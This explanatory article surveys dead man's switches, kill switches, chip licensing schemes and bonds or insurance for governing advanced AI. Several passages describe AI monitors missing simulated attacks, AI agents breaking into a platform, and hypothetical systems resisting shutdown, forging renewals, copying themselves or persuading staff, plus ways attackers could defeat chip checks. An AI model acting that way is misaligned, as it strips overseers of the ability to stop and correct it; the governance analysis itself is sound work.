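# Dead man's switches and bonds as mechanisms for governing advanced AI

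## What dead man's switches and bonds are, and what problem they address

A dead man's switch is a control that stops a system automatically unless someone keeps confirming that it may continue. A bond, as used here, is money that someone commits in advance and stands to lose if a specified event occurs. Railways have fitted dead man's switches to trains since the early twentieth century, and insurers have used catastrophe bonds to pass hurricane and earthquake losses to investors since the 1990s. Researchers and policy writers now propose versions of both for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where harm might come quickly and cost more than the responsible company could pay.

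Dead man's switches and bonds both fix the consequence of a danger in advance. Usually, somebody has to notice that a machine is dangerous and persuade whoever is in charge to act before the harm spreads. A dead man's switch stops the system if nobody renews its permission, and a bond transfers money if an event named in the contract takes place. People still have to argue about the terms, but they do so when they draft the contract or review the permission, while there is still time.

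Detection, on which everything else usually depends, is currently weak. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, a September 2026 survey of the shutdown tools that AI companies are building, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested its automated monitors on 40 specially designed simulated attacks in 10 trials. The monitors missed the same 20 attacks in all 10 trials and caught only 8 every time. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July 2026. But OpenAI overhauled its response system after that break-in, so the claim is poor evidence of how the system would perform in the next one.

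### Acting on silence, on an order or on a warning sign

The most familiar dead man's switch is a pedal that a train driver keeps pressed while the train is moving. If the driver's foot comes off, the power cuts out and the emergency brakes go on, without anyone having to diagnose what is wrong with the driver. The pedal alone can fail if the driver collapses onto it. This happened at Waterfall, south of Sydney, in January 2003, when a driver had a heart attack and his slumped body held the pedal down. The train derailed at high speed on a curve, and seven people died. To guard against this, many railways add a vigilance device, which requires the driver to release the pedal and press it again at regular intervals (about every 30 seconds on a common German type).

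Proposals for AI mostly follow this later design. They rely on renewed authorisation, meaning permission to operate expires after a fixed time, called the renewal period, and somebody must then grant it again.

Computers contain a related device, the watchdog timer. It counts down, and a working program keeps restarting the count. If a fault freezes the program, the count runs out, and the timer puts the machine into a safe state and typically reboots it. The train pedal relies on a person to confirm that all is well, but a watchdog relies on the machine it supervises, so it catches a program that has crashed and misses one that is running smoothly and doing harm. If an AI system could issue its own renewals, its dead man's switch would be no better than a watchdog timer.

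A kill switch does nothing until someone decides to use it. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, has developed one for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to Axios, an operator can halt a single request, one agent or a company's entire account, which blocks the credentials the agent needs. Lawmakers have tended to take the same approach. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to build the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a model large enough to be covered (*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). If the people with authority over a kill switch hesitate, or never learn of the danger, the system keeps running.

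A tripwire is a control that acts when a particular warning sign appears. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers a tripwire that automatically shuts a system down once its general-purpose capability passes some level. He describes the standard worry that a system pursuing almost any objective has a reason to stay switched on, since it can achieve nothing once it is off. By the time its capability reaches the chosen level, it may already be able to prevent the shutdown.

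Real procedures can mix these types. Under OpenAI's new rules, an AI monitor reads an agent's chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces as it works) and alerts staff to anything dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This resembles a dead man's switch because staff must pause the activity if they are still unsure, but a person has to carry out the pause, and the 30 minutes begin only if the monitor raises an alarm.

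A true dead man's switch doesn't need an alarm to trigger it, but it will also stop safe systems whenever the person who renews them is ill, slow or locked out. Conitzer's worry applies here too, because a system capable of disabling a tripwire might also disable a timer or forge a renewal. People also defeat these devices. Motorboats carry a cord that cuts the engine if the driver goes overboard, but some drivers tie it to the boat because wearing it is a nuisance, and several have died as a result.

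### Safe and dangerous defaults

Stopping is usually safe for a train but not for an aircraft in flight. If the pilot stops responding, some light aircraft therefore keep the engine running and either descend to a lower altitude or fly to the nearest airport and land.

A missing signal can also set off a weapon, a design that engineers call fail-deadly. The best-known example is Perimeter, the Soviet nuclear system nicknamed the "dead hand". The journalist Nicholas Thompson described how it worked in an interview published by KPBS (2009). Someone in the defence ministry had to switch it on during a crisis. The system then checked for evidence of a nuclear strike on Soviet soil and, if it found any, tried to reach the ministry. A reply meant that leaders were still alive, so the system shut itself off. If no reply came, the power to launch passed to a junior officer in a bunker.

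On Thompson's account, then, silence transferred the decision to another person. Accounts differ, however, and one former Soviet general described a fully automatic launch. Thompson also thought the system made the world safer on the whole, because leaders who knew that retaliation would follow in any case did not have to decide within ten minutes whether a radar signal was an attack or a flock of geese.

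Designers of a dead man's switch must decide what counts as confirmation and what happens if it doesn't arrive. Supporters of using the switch for AI want the system to halt in that case. Halting is an easy choice for a model still in training, but a harder one once AI is part of power grids, communication networks or the financial system. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* warns that shutting AI down at that point could itself cause civilisation-scale damage.

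### Who loses money after a disaster

In finance, a bond is a loan that investors can trade. They lend a sum, the principal, receive regular payments, and get the principal back at the end. In law and commerce, a bond can also mean a pledge that someone forfeits if they fail to meet an obligation. Writers on AI risk use both senses, and often discuss liability insurance, which is neither, alongside them. The simplest way to tell the three apart is by who loses money after a disaster.

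With a catastrophe bond, investors take on part of the risk of a disaster. An issuer, usually an insurer, sells them a security and makes a yearly payment, called a coupon, in return for bearing that risk. If a disaster meets the trigger, a condition written into the bond in advance, the issuer keeps some or all of the principal to pay for losses. *What role do catastrophe bonds play in managing the physical risks* (2024), from LSE's Grantham Institute, traces the instrument to American disasters of the 1990s, above all Hurricane Andrew. That storm caused over $26 billion of damage in 1992 and bankrupted 11 insurance companies, and the industry began looking for others to share the risk. The institute cautions that the usual structure transfers risk but does little to reduce it, a limitation that will matter for AI.

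With a performance bond, the developer puts up money, or a guarantee, and forfeits it if it causes harm or breaks its obligations. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) analyses the closest relative in the economics of accidents, the minimum asset requirement. This rule requires a firm to hold a certain amount of wealth before it may take part in a dangerous activity. A performance bond goes further, because the developer has already committed the money as security.

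Under liability insurance, the developer pays a premium, and the insurer pays the compensation that the developer legally owes to people it has harmed. If a court finds the developer not liable, the insurer owes the victims nothing, however large the disaster.

Suppose a disaster costs $1 billion and each instrument covers the full amount.

| Instrument | What releases the money | Who loses the $1 billion | What the developer loses |
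|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe bond | The disaster meets the trigger | Investors | Nothing beyond any coupons it has paid |
| Performance bond | The developer causes harm or breaks an obligation | The developer | The $1 billion it put up |
| Liability insurance | The developer is legally liable | The insurer | Any share of the loss that the policy leaves to it, and probably a higher premium later |

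The last column matters most for safety. A performance bond gives the developer a direct reason to take care. A catastrophe bond or an insurance policy can do so only if the coupon or premium rises with the danger, so that carelessness costs the developer money before anything goes wrong. If the price stays flat, the developer has less reason to be careful than it would without the cover, which economists call moral hazard.

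### The judgment-proof problem

The classic argument for such instruments is that, although the law already makes people pay for the harm they cause, some parties cannot pay in full. These parties are called judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the law-and-economics scholar Steven Shavell (1986) showed that a judgment-proof party treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to its assets. Someone who owns $30,000 faces the same penalty for an accident that costs $100,000 as for one that costs $30,000.

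His model is short. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, *L* the loss if the accident happens, and *y* the firm's assets. The best level of care for society makes the total of precaution and expected harm as small as possible:

x + p(x) · L

A firm that must pay for any harm it causes, and that weighs only its average gains and losses, makes a different sum as small as possible:

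x + p(x) · y

When *y* is smaller than *L*, any reduction in the probability of an accident is worth less to the firm than to everyone else, so the firm spends too little on safety.

With numbers of the size that people discuss for AI, a firm worth $10 billion might take a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. But the firm can lose at most the $10 billion it has, so its expected loss is 1% of that, or $100 million, which is one cent for every dollar of expected harm. If a $1 billion safety measure would remove the risk entirely, buying it would leave society $9 billion better off but the firm $900 million worse off, so the firm has no financial reason to buy it. The cap on the firm's losses also distorts its decision about whether to build the system at all, because a project that would earn it $500 million looks attractive despite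 the $10 billion of expected harm.

Shavell found the problem milder under a negligence rule, because a firm can avoid all liability by taking proper care. In the example, though, no firm would gain by meeting a standard of care that cost more than $100 million.

One also cannot count on such firms to insure themselves. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. For the AI firm, that share is 99%, and a fair premium for full coverage would be $10 billion, the company's entire value.

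Compulsory insurance is an obvious remedy, but Shavell showed that it can make firms either more or less careful. If insurers can observe how careful a firm is and charge accordingly, the firm takes the right amount of care. If they cannot, a fully insured firm may take less care than an uninsured one, which has its own assets to lose. Requiring a minimum level of assets instead shuts out firms that could pay for the expected harm of their activities but not for the worst case.

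A firm can't pay more than it has, so its liability is limited in practice even if no statute sets a limit. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), the insurance researcher Cristian Trout argues that a legal limit well above what developers could pay, combined with compulsory insurance, would therefore be an improvement.

The number of AI companies in this position depends on the size of the disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that Trout thinks commercial insurers could cover. (He works for a company that insures AI risks.) He estimates that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each absorb it, that smaller startups plausibly could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might or might not persuade investors to rescue them. A $1 trillion liability would exceed the net assets of even the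 four large companies, which Trout puts in the hundreds of billions each, although their stock-market values were higher. His company figures date from mid-2025 and are already out of date.

### Where supporters and critics part

One dispute is over how much of an AI system a dead man's switch could stop. The switch stops only the machines that contain it, and a powerful system may run on many computers in many places. Supporters favour hardware mechanisms, particularly offline licensing, under which an AI chip stops or slows down unless it has a valid signed licence. Critics ask how many chips and copied models would fall outside any such scheme, and whether it would stop the system in time.

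An off switch also raises problems of control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which calls for the world to build an "off switch" for AI, lists several open problems: which authority should hold the switch, when to press it, and how to keep it from being used by human hackers or by a misaligned AI trying to disable other AI systems. Automatic expiry removes the need to decide when to press the switch, but the other problems remain, and a lapse could harm everyone who relies on the system.

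On the financial side, people disagree about whether anyone can price the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists catastrophe bonds among the institutions that might cover society-wide AI disasters. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that no market in these bonds has formed because there is no accepted trigger for a payout. A measurable event, such as an outage at an AI provider, may not match the losses people suffer, a mismatch known as basis risk. Human extinction would leave nobody to collect a payout. Trout grants that no commercial insurer can cover it, but expects that precautions against smaller catastrophes would often reduce the risk from the largest ones too.

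The deepest disagreement may be over whether money is what motivates AI developers. Trout objects that the firm in Shavell's model cares only about its current assets, and not about future profits or anything other than money. He asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. He guesses that they would not, and thinks the race for market share influences them more.

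## The case for AI chips that stop without a renewed licence

A dead man's switch for AI has to be hard for the people running the AI to bypass. Software is a poor place for the switch, because anyone who holds a trained model can copy it and remove any code that checks for permission. Supporters of renewed authorisation therefore mostly favour putting the switch in hardware. Frontier models run on AI chips, specialised processors that carry out huge numbers of calculations in parallel, and nobody can copy a chip over the internet.

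*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues for regulating AI through chips because a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold, whereas data and algorithms spread freely. The computation used in the largest training runs had grown more than fourfold a year over the previous decade, and the handful of companies at the frontier typically trained such systems on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Very few firms make these chips. Nvidia dominates the design, TSMC in Taiwan dominates the manufacturing, and the Dutch company ASML supplies essential equipment. In 2023, fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced were high-end AI chips for data centres, so a rule aimed at them need not affect phones or cars.

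Running a finished model for millions of people also takes many chips, so a switch in the hardware would affect large-scale use as well as training. A single copy needs far fewer chips, and smuggled, older and foreign chips are a separate problem. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility review of 20 proposed mechanisms, adds that big training sites use so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

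Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a practical reason to prefer chips that need regular permission to run over chips with an ordinary kill switch. A stop order can't reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. A chip that needs regular permission will stop there anyway, because the permission doesn't arrive.

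### From expiring tokens to licensed chips

An early version of the idea appeared in *Crypto-fed Computation*, a blog post by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2022). He imagined chips with built-in locks that needed a steady stream of cryptographic keys. Without the keys, a chip would drop to a small fraction of its normal capability or stop working. Whoever supplied the keys would also know how many had gone out and to whom, and therefore where the world's computing was happening.

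Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, credit Aguirre and extend the idea in two short entries. The first describes a "crypto drip" of digital tokens that a chip uses up as it works. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would share them out among its machines. The second makes the tokens expire after a short time, so that a project cannot hoard them and carry on for months after the regulator cuts it off. Every system that depends on the tokens then stops soon after the supply does. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to dangerous laboratory bacteria that need a rare chemical to live, and so die if they escape. They call it an "AI kill switch", but it is a dead man's switch, because the systems stop unless the issuer keeps supplying tokens.

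Their main proposal, which is far more ambitious, is hardware that runs only software carrying a mathematical proof of its safety. A token shows only that somebody approved the project, and that approval is no more reliable than the judgment of whoever gave it.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, brought the idea into policy debate in January 2024. Its report *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) starts from American controls on chip exports, which CNAS considers weak on their own. To work, the controls have to be so broad that they hurt American firms. Knight's *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (2024) explains that the think tank suggested a government or an international regulator could issue licences to chips and renew them periodically. Refusing to renew a licence would cut off access to AI training. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the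 report, told Knight that designers could also make permission to deploy a model depend on its score on a safety evaluation.

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a related scheme the same month and called it offline licensing, which became the usual name. According to Ansari, a chip under this scheme drops to 1% of its performance when its licence runs out. RAND compared the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that locks and unlocks features of a processor.

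### How a chip checks a licence

Petrie (2024) worked out the simplest version in detail in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. His design uses firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware. The regulator uses a secret number, called a private key, to compute a digital signature from the contents of each licence. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one. If someone alters a single digit of the licence, the check fails. A chip that holds the public key can therefore verify that a licence is genuine while offline, meaning without contacting anybody.

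The licence itself is a small file. It names one chip, carries a licence number, and grants a certain amount of use. Petrie measures use in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work, and his example grants 10^15 of them. On a chip that ticks 1.65 billion times a second, that lasts about a week:

10^15 ÷ (1.65 × 10^9 per second) ≈ 606,000 seconds ≈ 7 days

The process then runs as follows.

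1. When the chip starts up, it first confirms that the manufacturer signed the firmware and that the version is not too old.
2. It searches its memory for a licence. The licence must name this chip, carry a higher number than any the chip has used before, grant a sensible amount of use, and bear the regulator's signature.
3. If no licence passes, the chip reports that it needs one and does no other work.
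4. If a licence passes, the chip records the licence number in protected memory and adds the new allowance to its meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

The chip's identity in step 2 stops an owner from running thousands of chips on one licence, and the rising number stops anyone from using the same licence twice.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead proposes giving each chip a budget of arithmetic operations, the usual measure of the size of a training run, and shutting the chip down or severely slowing it when the budget runs out. That would suit a rule limiting model size. Petrie wanted only to turn chips on or off, so he could use clock cycles, which every AI chip can already count.

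If a licence allows a set amount of use rather than use until a set date, an owner could save up licences and keep running chips after the regulator stops issuing licences. Petrie suggests that regulators withhold new licences until each chip has provided signed evidence that it used the old ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a licence with an expiry date, which deals with hoarding more directly. But the chip then needs a clock that its owner can't turn back.

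### A cluster of 100,000 chips, one week at a time

Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips under Petrie's design, and its licences expire at midnight on Sunday. On Thursday, staff collect the chips' identity numbers and send them to the regulator with the company's name, the chips' location and the purpose of the work. Petrie thinks staff could send this through a web portal or even by email, so the chips themselves can stay disconnected.

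The regulator checks the application against its records. If it is satisfied, it signs 100,000 licences, one for each chip, each with the next number in that chip's sequence. If each licence is a kilobyte, the batch is 100 megabytes, which fits easily on a memory stick. Normally, the chip manufacturer's servers could pass the files on to the company. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that someone could carry them into an isolated data centre on a drive. When the meters reach zero on Sunday night, each chip briefly checks its new licence and continues working.

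Now suppose the regulator learns on Wednesday night that a model trained on this cluster has a dangerous capability, and it refuses the next batch. Nothing happens at first. The chips have four days of allowance left, during which the company can still do 400,000 chip-days of work. If the licences last a time *T* and each chip holds *k* spare ones, the delay between a refusal and the stop lies somewhere between

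k · T and (k + 1) · T

and averages (*k* + ½) · *T* if the refusal comes at a random moment. With weekly licences and no spares, the average is three and a half days. One spare licence per chip, which an operator might well want as protection against late paperwork, raises it to ten and a half. A regulator that needs to stop a system within the hour would need some other control as well.

At midnight on Sunday the meters run out, the chips report that they need licences, and the work stops. Nobody at the regulator had to find the cluster or enter the building. But the lapse only halts computation. The trained model is still on the company's disks, and since staff knew the deadline, they had time to save everything. New licences restart the cluster if the company settles the matter with the regulator. The switch can't stop the company from running the model on other chips that have no licence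 check.

RAND's gentler version would slow the cluster to 1% of full speed, equivalent to 1,000 chips running normally. That is far too little computing power to train a frontier model in any useful time, but enough to run some copies of a finished one. The choice between stopping and slowing the chips therefore depends on whether the danger comes from training the next model or running an existing one.

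### Whether existing chips could do it

Petrie argued that existing AI chips could support offline licensing within a year, through a firmware update alone, if they had three fairly common security features.

- Firmware verification means that the chip runs only firmware signed by its manufacturer. Without it, an owner could load a version with no licence check.
- Rollback protection stops the chip from going back to older firmware, which the manufacturer also signed but which predates the check. The chip keeps a record of the oldest version it may run, and that record can only move forward.
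- Secure non-volatile memory keeps its contents when the power is off and is hard for an outsider to rewrite. The chip needs it to remember which licences it has used.

The evidence that real chips have these features is indirect. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 describes the first two. Petrie infers the third because the chip must store its minimum firmware version somewhere. He did not test a chip, and he says public documentation is limited.

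He also could not tell how much protected memory is free. He guesses tens or hundreds of bits, which would limit how many licences a chip could accept in its lifetime. Weekly licences over five years come to 260. If each one used up a bit, a chip with 50 spare bits would run out within a year. Restarts would use up the bits faster, because in the basic design a chip loses the rest of its current licence when it powers down. The regulator could issue longer licences, but then a refusal to renew would take longer to stop the chip. Or the chip could request fresh permission every time it starts, which needs no record of past licences but complicates the system.

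Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take roughly three months to engineer and a sturdier version six. He thought the work was probably simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some chips in 2021, because those had to distinguish one kind of work from another. This assumes that the manufacturer agrees to write the firmware or is required to. Owners of chips already sold must then install it, and Petrie suggested using regulation, warranty terms or access to future chip purchases to persuade or require them to do so.

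The year Petrie allowed has passed. Ansari's April 2026 review rates hardware off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype. It rates licensing that builds on chips' existing security features as near-term, meaning that it needs engineering but no fundamental research, though only for settings where nobody mounts a serious physical attack. Petrie's claim looks reasonable as an estimate of the work involved, but as a forecast it depended on a decision that manufacturers had not made, according to the public record Ansari reviewed.

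Petrie concedes that the firmware runs on hardware the owner possesses, so a capable attacker might defeat the check unless the hardware is also changed. He responds that such attacks might need expensive equipment and could be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This argument is fairly strong for training, because a dozen unlocked chips are far too few to train a frontier model. It is weaker against a government with good laboratories and plenty of time. The design also depends on keeping the signing keys secret, and Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence so that one stolen key would not be enough.

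He saw the firmware version as a stopgap. Future chips with better protection could use the same licences and approval process, so a regulator could start with firmware and strengthen the hardware later.

### Thousands of switches on one chip

Petrie's attempt at that stronger hardware is the embedded off-switch, which he proposed in 2025. It uses thousands of tiny circuits, which he calls security blocks, spread across the chip instead of one check in the firmware. Each block, which he describes as a "deadman's switch", works independently and controls a small but essential piece of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or routing data.

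A block starts with an allowance of zero every time the chip powers on. It generates a random number, which the owner passes to whoever authorises use. The authoriser sends back a signed licence that is valid only for that number, so the owner can't reuse an old one. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance, then subtracts one for every operation it permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the logic it controls, and the chip as a whole no longer computes correctly. The blocks need to hold only a public key, so the chip holds no secret to steal.

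The circuits would take up little room. Petrie estimates that one block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

In most computer security the attacker has the advantage. The defender has to succeed every time, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Petrie argues that locking a chip can turn this around, because the attacker would have to get past every block without damaging the logic beside it. Suppose an attacker has a 99.9% chance of getting past any single block, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of getting past all 10,000 is then

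0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000. And that is for one chip, when training a frontier model takes tens of thousands.

The arithmetic holds only if an attacker must circumvent every block. Petrie states this requirement in the introduction but later refers to disabling the majority of blocks. The attacker in the example would fail on about ten blocks per chip, and so would nearly always succeed if a chip could still do useful work with 30 blocks stopped. Designers would have to show that even a few halted blocks spoil the results.

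The blocks must also fail independently. A flaw in a shared design, or the theft of a signing key, could open all of them at once, and then 10,000 blocks would protect no better than one. Petrie proposes mixing several types of block on the same chip, including some that use no cryptography, requiring several parties to cooperate before anyone can sign, and using different keys for different batches of chips. With these measures, redundancy does seem to make more work for an attacker, although nobody has yet measured how much.

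Renewal would also require sending more data than under the firmware scheme. Each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers per renewal, so the cluster of 100,000 chips would send out about a gigabyte. Petrie admits that this could worry operators who isolate their data centres to keep data from leaking. He suggests licences that last for days, to leave time for repairs if the connection to the authoriser fails.

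He mainly aims to stop a secret, well-funded group, on the scale of a $1 billion project, from unlocking chips in large numbers. He treats resistance to a national government as a more ambitious goal. Ansari doubts the layout because the blocks lie exposed across the surface of the chip, with no single protective boundary around them. Petrie replies, in effect, that anyone who tampers with an exposed block also risks breaking the part of the chip it controls. Settling this would require testing a physical chip, and none has been built yet.

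### Chips that enforce agreed rules

Offline licensing and embedded off-switches either let the whole chip run or stop it. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would enforce more specific rules. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, secure processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this processor, which can block it, encrypt it or keep a verifiable record of it. If the enclosure detects tampering, it wipes its secrets and permanently disables the chip.

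Because the rules are software, they can be specific. The processor could cap the total computation in a training run or require safety evaluations during large runs. It could also require an unexpired licence only for computations above a certain size, so that a hospital's image-analysis program would run without one on the same type of chip that halts an unapproved frontier model.

The dead man's switch in this design is a recurring firmware update. If the secure processor did not install new firmware every three months, say, it would block the chip. A set number of authorised parties, for instance five out of seven, would have to sign each update, so no government could change the rules alone. Under the proposal, the device would never send information out without its owner's permission and review, and it is meant to work in an isolated data centre. The whole design is also meant to be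 open source, so that rival countries can inspect it for hidden controls.

Compulsory updates raise the fear that owners will have to accept whatever rules come next. One proposal is that a chip could always return to a permanently approved baseline, such as one that only limits how many chips may work together. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) similarly notes that requiring a licence for any use at all would be "effectively a remote off-switch", and suggests softening this by always allowing some basic set of safe actions.

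With the baseline, a chip that misses a renewal drops to a condition its designers judged safe, like the aircraft that descends to a lower altitude when its pilot stops responding. Small clusters keep working and large training runs stop. This should make owners more willing to accept the scheme, and it limits the damage if the signatories quarrel or disappear. But small groups of chips could still run existing models, so the baseline works better against dangers from training than against a model already at large.

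| | Firmware licensing | Embedded off-switches | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check happens | Firmware on the AI chip | Thousands of circuits across the AI chip | A second processor in a sealed enclosure |
| What a lapse does | The chip halts | The blocks halt, and the chip no longer computes correctly | The processor blocks the chip, or returns it to baseline rules |
| What it can control | Total use | Total use, with finer control left to later work | Specific kinds of work |
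| New hardware needed | None, if the chip has the three security features | A new generation of chips | A secure processor and enclosure for each chip |
| Main technical worry | Physical attack | A flaw that all the blocks share | One processor on which everything depends |

For rules within one country, where data-centre operators mostly cooperate, Ansari favours adapting the usage counters that chips already contain. These are cheap, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. For checking an international agreement, Ansari prefers the sealed flexHEG design, because a single enclosure is easier to harden than a whole chip surface. No published work estimates how much the design's second processor would slow the chip down by handling all its traffic. Petrie and colleagues also note this gap, and are confident that some variant is feasible but unsure whether it can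 be secure enough with an acceptable loss of performance.

### What exists and what is only designed

Several of the technologies needed for chips that stop without a renewed licence are already in commercial use. A December 2024 CNAS working paper reports that Google uses security hardware to check remotely that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised, and that many video games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. Intel sells processor features that customers unlock. The H100 can verify its own firmware and produce signed statements about its state.

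These products show that the basic techniques work, but mostly under easier conditions. Google is protecting its own machines, so it has no wish to defeat the check. The games come closer because the computer's owner may be the one trying to cheat, though with far less to gain than the operator of a forbidden training run. Ansari describes a substantial but narrowing gap between commercial protection and protection that would hold against a state with physical possession of the chip. Ansari also thinks perfect security is the wrong standard. Nuclear inspectors make cheating likely to be detected, even though it remains possible, and a chip that reveals tampering could serve the same purpose if inspectors visit.

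There is little evidence on complete systems that stop chips when a licence lapses. The firmware design and the embedded off-switches are proposals, and neither has a published test on an AI chip. The flexHEG team reported in August 2024 that work was under way on a demonstration unit made from off-the-shelf parts and costing less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor. The team did not intend it to meet their full security requirements.

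Governments and chip makers have moved faster on a related idea, tracking where chips are. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report from around the start of December 2026, says that Nvidia will require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its location-tracking technology. The proposed Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department introduce location checks for advanced AI chips. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, it would also direct the department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which had yet to pass. Location checks alone would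 not make a chip stop without a licence, but regulators could renew licences only for chips that have confirmed their location.

Supporters want the engineering to start well before anyone decides to use it. O'Gara and colleagues argue that research can't wait for the danger to become clear, because hardware changes take so long to reach the market. They say the aim for now should be to give governments and developers the option of using such tools. Ansari cites a CNAS estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms fully, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have them. Even if work had begun when the CNAS report came out in January 2024, that point would not come until sometime between the middle of 2029 and the start of 2032. Ansari warns that the concentration of chipmaking in a few firms, on which the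 approach depends, may not last much longer than that.

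## The case for requiring institutions to renew permission

A chip can check that a licence carries a genuine signature, but not whether the decision to grant the licence was sound. Renewed authorisation therefore needs an institution as well as a device. The proposals differ in who renews the permission, how often, on what evidence, and what stops if it isn't renewed. Some need no special chips, because a law, a contract or a company rule can also make permission lapse.

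### What happens while people hesitate

Overseers are often slow to act. They may want better evidence, disagree about whose job it is to act, or fear the blame for shutting down a popular product by mistake. With a kill switch, the AI system keeps running while they delay, but under renewed authorisation it must stop if its permission expires before they renew it. The developer usually knows most about the system and loses most from a stop, so it has good reason to give the overseers the evidence they need before the deadline.

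The price is that some safe systems will stop too. Suppose the deadline arrives and the overseers still can't decide. Let *q* be the chance that the system is dangerous, *H* the harm if a dangerous system keeps running, and *C* the cost of stopping a safe one. If a stop would prevent the harm, stopping by default does less damage on average when

q · H > (1 − q) · C

If letting a dangerous system run would cause $1 trillion in harm and a needless stop would cost $1 billion, stopping is the better default whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 0.1%. If hospitals and power companies depend on the system and a needless stop would cost $100 billion, that threshold rises to about 9%. The argument is therefore strongest for systems still in training or testing, when a needless stop costs less.

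Supporters also make the political argument that a developer confident that its systems are safe gives up little by agreeing to the rule, because it expects to pass every renewal. This holds only if renewals are quick and reliable. A company that fears losing a week of work to a missing signature will object even if it has no doubts about safety.

### A timer on the power supply

The simplest dead man's switch needs no cryptography. A mechanical timer controls an electric switch between a cluster of AI chips and its power supply, and an operator has to reset the timer regularly, say every week. If nobody does, the switch opens and the chips lose power. Designers could leave just enough power on to avoid damaging the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

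Here the company's own staff renew the permission, and each renewal shows only that someone with access is still able and willing to turn a dial. That is enough if an AI system seizes control of the cluster and locks the staff out, because the system would lose power within the week. But it might first copy itself elsewhere or persuade an employee to keep resetting the timer. Supporters accept that a system far more intelligent than people could probably get round such a device, and they intend it for the weaker systems that come earlier.

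A timer that stops the chips unless someone resets it does not, by itself, protect against a developer that underestimates the danger. A technician can reset it every week without assessing the model, and the company loses money if the chips stop. Someone outside the company therefore needs to decide whether to renew permission.

Companies will probably resist an outside audit that they must pass every year to stay open, but they might agree more readily to one that happens only after a serious incident. The leading AI companies would agree in advance on a list of such incidents. If one occurred at any of these companies, all of them would undergo an audit within a month, and the company responsible would halt operations until its own audit was complete.

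This plan begins as a tripwire, since a listed incident closes the company responsible. It then works like a dead man's switch, because the company stays closed unless the auditors finish their work. A company that thinks such incidents are unlikely can expect to lose little by signing. But the plan still depends on somebody noticing the incident, and the company best placed to notice it would also have the most reason to argue that it did not belong on the list.

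### Weekly signatures from three international bodies

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) proposes a renewal that no single company or government could grant alone. Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, is wary of central control. His first choice for governing AI is legal liability. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

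Buterin would put a trusted chip in all new industrial-scale AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military. He does not name the bodies.

Buterin's signers would issue the same signatures for every device, so they would have to authorise every machine in the scheme or none of them. They could stop a single reckless company only by stopping everyone else as well. In Petrie's firmware scheme, each licence applies to one chip, so a regulator can cut off one company and leave the rest alone.

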